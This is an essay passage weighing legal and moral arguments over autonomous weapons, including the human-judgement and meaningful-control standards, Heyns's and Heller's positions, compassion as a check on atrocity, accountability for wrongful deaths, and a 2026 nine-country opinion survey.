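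The existing law that Russia relies on includes a duty to refuse. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. The word "apparent" makes the duty hard to apply to autonomous weapons. A pilot who sees children on his screen has to break off the attack, but if a drone has lost its link and its software does not look for children, their presence never becomes apparent to anyone, and the duty may never arise.

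### Judgement or control?

Governments and campaigners argue mostly over two phrases. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners use "meaningful human control", by which they mean being able to understand, foresee and stop a weapon's attacks. Neither phrase has an agreed legal definition, and Just Security considers them equally ambiguous. The American phrase is deliberately vague. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

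The two phrases still give different answers in some cases, at least on a plain reading.

| Case | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic gun shoots down incoming shells, and its operator has half a second to override it | Satisfied, with no senior review | Doubtful, because half a second is too short to stop much |
| A weapon without a radio link circles for an hour and attacks any enemy radar it detects | Possible, if senior officials approve the weapon and a commander judges the area suitable | Not satisfied, because nobody can stop it |
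| A pilot locks a drone on to a tank and loses the link for the last 36 seconds | Satisfied, because the pilot selected the tank | Arguable, because he can foresee the attack but not stop it |
| An officer approves names from a software-made list at 20 seconds each | The directive probably does not apply | Not satisfied, unless he knows why each name is there |

A judgement made in advance satisfies the American standard, while the campaigners also consider what a person can do during the attack. The campaigners seem to be right about the second and fourth cases, because conditions around the radar can change within an hour and the officer with the list adds almost nothing. The first case is harder for them. Few people object to a gun that destroys shells over a base, but a strict demand that someone be able to stop every attack would forbid it. Campaigners can allow an exception for defence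 against objects, but their standard would then also depend on context, as the Americans say any standard must.

Rules that depend on context can still be specific, because governments could set different minimums for different situations. For a planned strike on a building, a rule could require a recent image, a second source that does not rely on the same database, and a named officer with the power to remove the building from the target list. The planners who put the school at Minab on the first day's list could have met all three conditions. The rule would not have to cover a ship under missile attack, which could not meet them.

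## Is it wrong in itself to leave killing to a machine that cannot feel?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that made very few mistakes. Suppose a machine at the imaginary checkpoint stopped as many attackers as the frightened guard did, but shot 6 civilians instead of 302. Anyone who still preferred the guard would need a reason that did not depend on the number of mistakes. Philosophers call such reasons deontological, because they concern the nature of the act rather than how many people die.

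In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer discusses a useful test case he calls the naked soldier, an enemy whom the law allows a soldier to shoot but who, at that moment, looks like any other human being. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day so much that he had not noticed he was exposed. They debated whether to kill him, then scared him away. In another of Walzer's cases, from the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

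An autonomous weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have fired at both Germans. Neither shot would have been a mistake, so if the shots were morally wrong, better sensors could not solve the problem.

### Must the killer have something to lose?

Some critics think that killing has to cost the killer something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer risks his life or bears the psychological weight of what he has done.
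2. A machine has no life to risk and no conscience to trouble.
3. Therefore it is wrong to let a machine kill.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this idealises soldiers. He points out that few soldiers in a firefight have time to think about what it means to take a life, and that most just want to survive. The argument would also condemn weapons that nearly everyone accepts, since a bomber crew at 25,000 feet or a gunner firing a missile at a target 50 miles away may risk very little.

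Heller argues that killing does not always trouble the killer, and quotes a drone pilot who compared it to squashing an ant. But the remark seems to come from Steven Green, an American infantryman who told a reporter in 2006 how little he had felt after shooting a man at a checkpoint in Iraq. A court later convicted Green of raping an Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family. The correction strengthens Heller's point, because Green was in a war zone and close to the man he shot, and the killing still meant nothing to him.

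The requirement of danger fails because it implies that an army should expose its soldiers to avoidable risks, which would add deaths without helping the people they kill. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, the military ethicists Schwarz and Renic doubt that many critics hold this view. The requirement of conscience is more plausible, because an army in which nobody minds killing will probably kill too readily. But the use of an autonomous weapon can meet this requirement, because the officer who launches it can have a conscience about the killing.

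### What does an army owe the people it kills?

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, was more concerned with the victim. He wrote that a machine, being "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human being to decide afresh each time. His argument can be set out in four steps:

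1. An army wrongs a person, even a lawful target, if it kills him without a decision that takes seriously what he will lose.
2. Only a being that grasps what death is can make such a decision.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no such being has made a decision about that person.
4. Therefore the weapon wrongs the people it kills, however accurate it is.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that the law of war requires combatants to apply compassion and judgement. Heller answers that nothing in treaties or customary law obliges a soldier to spare an enemy who is fighting and has not surrendered. Heller seems to be right about the law, but a lawful act can still wrong the victim.

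Heller disputes the third step. He argues that whoever programs or launches a weapon has decided to kill, and that the weapon only carries out rules people chose. Militaries have also long killed people whom nobody singled out. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine in range. The CAPTOR mine, a Cold War weapon, listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

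Schwarz and Renic do not think the torpedo and the mine are comparable to the weapons that worry critics most, which will use AI to identify a much wider range of targets. They add that soldiers who fire at a suspected position may not know who is there, but they know what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller asks how such understanding would stop war from descending into barbarism. This does not address Heyns's argument, which is about what an army owes its victims and would apply even if human understanding saved nobody.

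Heller's examples are a stronger objection than his question, because anyone who wants to ban only the new weapons has to say how they differ from the older ones. The examples do not prove that the older weapons are acceptable, since people may have been too tolerant of them. But the difference between old and new seems to be one of degree. A crew that fires a torpedo at a sonar contact has just judged a particular situation. An officer who sends a drone to spend a day hunting for enemy soldiers across a district knows almost nothing about the people it will find. The third step is therefore close to true for long, wide searches and mostly false for short, narrow ones.

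An army that could look at the people it kills but chooses not to seems to take their deaths less seriously than one that cannot look. If an artillery shell had killed the German at Anzio, the gunners could not have known that he was admiring the weather. The result for him would have been the same if a drone had killed him, but its camera might have recorded him clearly without anyone looking at the picture.

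If the aim is to respect the possible victims, their wishes also matter. Most civilians at the checkpoint would surely choose the machine, while the German at Anzio would choose the British soldiers. Heyns's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to enemy soldiers, whom the law protects least, than to the civilians whom a better machine would save.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections. One is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so a machine that follows rules will get some cases wrong. This objection has dated, because much of today's software learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. It may still get hard cases wrong, but that is a matter for testing. The other objection would apply even to a machine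 that was always right:

1. There is something wrong with killing a person for bad reasons, or for no reason, even if he is a lawful target.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires.
3. Therefore there is always something wrong with letting a machine kill.

They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but who shoots only lawful targets. He would disturb most of us, although he obeys every rule. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is not moved at all by moral reasons. An army may recruit a few such people by accident, but it should not adopt a policy of sending them to war. They think that sending machines would be similar.

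The first premise is plausible as a judgement about people. We blame the racist because he should respond to moral reasons and instead acts on hatred. A machine couldn't have responded to moral reasons, and the people who send it have reasons of their own, good or bad. It is also unclear whether the victim has a claim that his killer act from a particular motive. Graves's sergeant may have shot the bather out of duty, hatred or pride in his aim. Knowing his motive would change our opinion of him, but probably not of whether he wronged the German.

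Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would reply that an autonomous weapon is more than a tool, because it chooses whom to kill. They accept the strange consequence that a land mine able to recognise soldiers and spare children would be open to a moral objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They agree that the first mine could still be better overall, and that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh the machine's failure to act for the right reasons. Their argument therefore gives only a modest reason against autonomous weapons, which saving enough lives would override.

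### Can compassion stop an unjust order?

Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a dictator could use emotionless robots against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. The reasoning is simple:

1. Soldiers who feel compassion for their victims sometimes refuse unjust orders.
2. A machine feels no compassion, so it will not refuse.
3. Therefore replacing soldiers with machines removes a check on atrocities.

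This is a claim about consequences, so it does not show that machine killing is wrong in itself. But a low error rate does not answer it, because a machine that kills the villagers it was sent to kill has made no error. In March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers killing unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers flown to safety, which a helicopter that only followed orders would not have done.

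Heller thinks critics greatly overestimate how much compassion restrains soldiers. Compassion does not prevent accidental killings, and he cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification. He argues that soldiers mostly go along with deliberate killings, and cites a list of 20 conflicts in which armed groups or governments were each intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. The My Lai massacre also supports his view, since soldiers killed hundreds of people before it ended. He also suggests that engineers could build a refusal to attack civilians into autonomous weapons, as in Arkin's ethical governor. Arkin has proposed requiring special permission from two people to change such a rule.

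The list of massacres shows that compassion often fails, but not how often it succeeds, because the list omits massacres that soldiers refused to carry out. The proposed lock would work best in an army that already wanted to obey the law, where it might well be more reliable than soldiers' consciences. But a government planning a massacre would control both of the people who can change the rule. It could change the software in every weapon at once, whereas it would have to win over or frighten thousands of soldiers separately. The argument from compassion is therefore still a reason to keep these weapons away from governments that might turn them on civilians.

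Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), describes guilt, hesitation and remorse as "moral friction" that prevents atrocity. On this view, some of the friction that Clausewitz saw as a hindrance to an army also protects the people in its way.

Compassion for enemy soldiers is harder to defend as a policy. The sergeant at Anzio complained that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may later kill prisoners or civilians, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, accepts that mercy is sometimes inappropriate but still wants to protect a soldier's freedom not to pull the trigger. That freedom is valuable to the soldier, but it may do little for the enemy. Graves's refusal to shoot delayed the shot only until he passed the rifle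 to someone else.

### An ideal soldier or an ideal machine?

Heller complains that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Schwarz and Renic deny that their objections depend on such a soldier, and accuse Heller of comparing real people with an ideal machine. They note that he relied on a company's claim that its software could sort photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78 per cent accuracy. Another of his figures, nearly 95 per cent accuracy in recognising weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

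Even if such a figure held up in war, a machine that accurate would flag more civilians than attackers at the imaginary checkpoint. If it correctly classified 94.78 per cent of each group, it would flag about 19 of the 20 attackers and 51 of the 980 civilians, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flagged would be innocent.

In his rejoinder, Heller agrees that company claims deserve scepticism, but says his argument does not depend on any fixed level of accuracy. He argues that a government should use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. He expects weapons to meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in crowded cities. If they never meet it anywhere, he says he will join the campaign against them. He complains that his critics' position, unlike his own, is not falsifiable.

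This criticism is unfair when applied to a moral principle, because casualty figures cannot refute a claim about what we owe to the people we kill. Heller himself wrote in 2023 that one either accepts or rejects the premises of such arguments. But he is right that Schwarz and Renic sometimes doubt that machines will do better than soldiers and sometimes reject the comparison altogether. Someone who rejects the comparison has to accept that more civilians may die as a result. Filler, who wants commanders to carry the moral burden of every use of force, argues that a commander who refuses a more precise system to keep his conscience clean is also responsible for the harm he could have avoided.

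None of the remaining premises justifies banning every autonomous weapon. Heyns's argument still counts heavily against weapons that search for people over a wide area for a long time, but much less against a gun that shoots down missiles, since missiles carry no people.

### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Sparrow has argued that it is unethical to send autonomous weapons to war unless someone can be held responsible for what they do. A court cannot punish a machine, and the people who built and launched it may not have intended or foreseen what happened. They can also blame one another, since the programmer, the manufacturer, the officer who approved the weapon and the one who launched it all contributed to the result.

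Heller replies that having many people involved can make it easier to find a guilty one. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested the weapon may have known that it could make this mistake, even if the officer who launched it did not. A court might then convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. Commanders can also be liable for crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent. In the case of Naser Orić, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors did not have to identify the individual culprits, as long as those culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

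If an autonomous weapon makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is guilty of a war crime. The same is true of human mistakes. A soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. The law therefore already leaves many wrongful deaths without a culprit. Autonomous weapons would make this worse only if they caused more such deaths or made guilty people harder to find, which is possible but not inevitable.

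Armies can also hold people responsible without convicting them of a crime. Filler's example is a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she is responsible for how her ship runs. An army could apply the same rule to an officer who launches an autonomous weapon. Imprisoning him for an accident he could not have foreseen would be unjust, but taking away his command is easier to justify, and the prospect of losing it would give him a reason to learn the weapon's limits.

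Records should help establish what happened. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, whereas an AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Without the recordings from the Vincennes, investigators might have believed the crew's reports that Flight 655 was descending.

But a record does not ensure that anyone is held accountable for what it shows. The navy had the data from Vincennes and later gave Captain Rogers a medal for his time in command. A log may show that the software gave a person a high score but not why, and a drone that loses its link may leave no log. The armed forces own the records and can keep them secret. Machines could leave better evidence than soldiers' memories, but only if the weapon stores it safely and outsiders can see it.

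### What people in nine countries think

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

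The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People in the other eight countries were on average neutral or mildly favourable. They may have been more favourable because the question described a defensive system attacking "enemy units" on a battlefield and mentioned no civilians. A question about a drone hunting for people in a town might have produced quite different answers. The survey also took place before the war with Iran and the strike on the school at Minab.

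People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions gave the autonomous system lower ratings, but a general belief that AI benefits society predicted the ratings about four times as strongly. The questions measuring that general belief covered, among other things, whether AI would help the economy grow and help political parties communicate with voters, neither of which has anything to do with whether a machine may kill someone. If such beliefs shape the ratings, the ratings are poor evidence about what is right.

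The survey also mostly asked people who do not expect to face these weapons, and it left out countries at war such as Ukraine and Russia. Even a large majority in favour could not show that an army treats its victims justly, because the victims might have good reason to disagree.

Public opinion has a small place in the argument. The Martens clause, a principle in the law of war since 1899, protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners cite it against autonomous weapons, and the survey gives them limited support, because people in all nine countries were least comfortable when a machine killed without a human involved. Opinion may also matter if killing by machine is wrong partly because it is insulting, since whether an act is insulting depends partly on how people understand it. But most of the arguments do not depend on insult.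 If Heyns is right that an army owes its victims a decision by someone who understands death, it owes them that decision even in a country where most voters approve of the machine.
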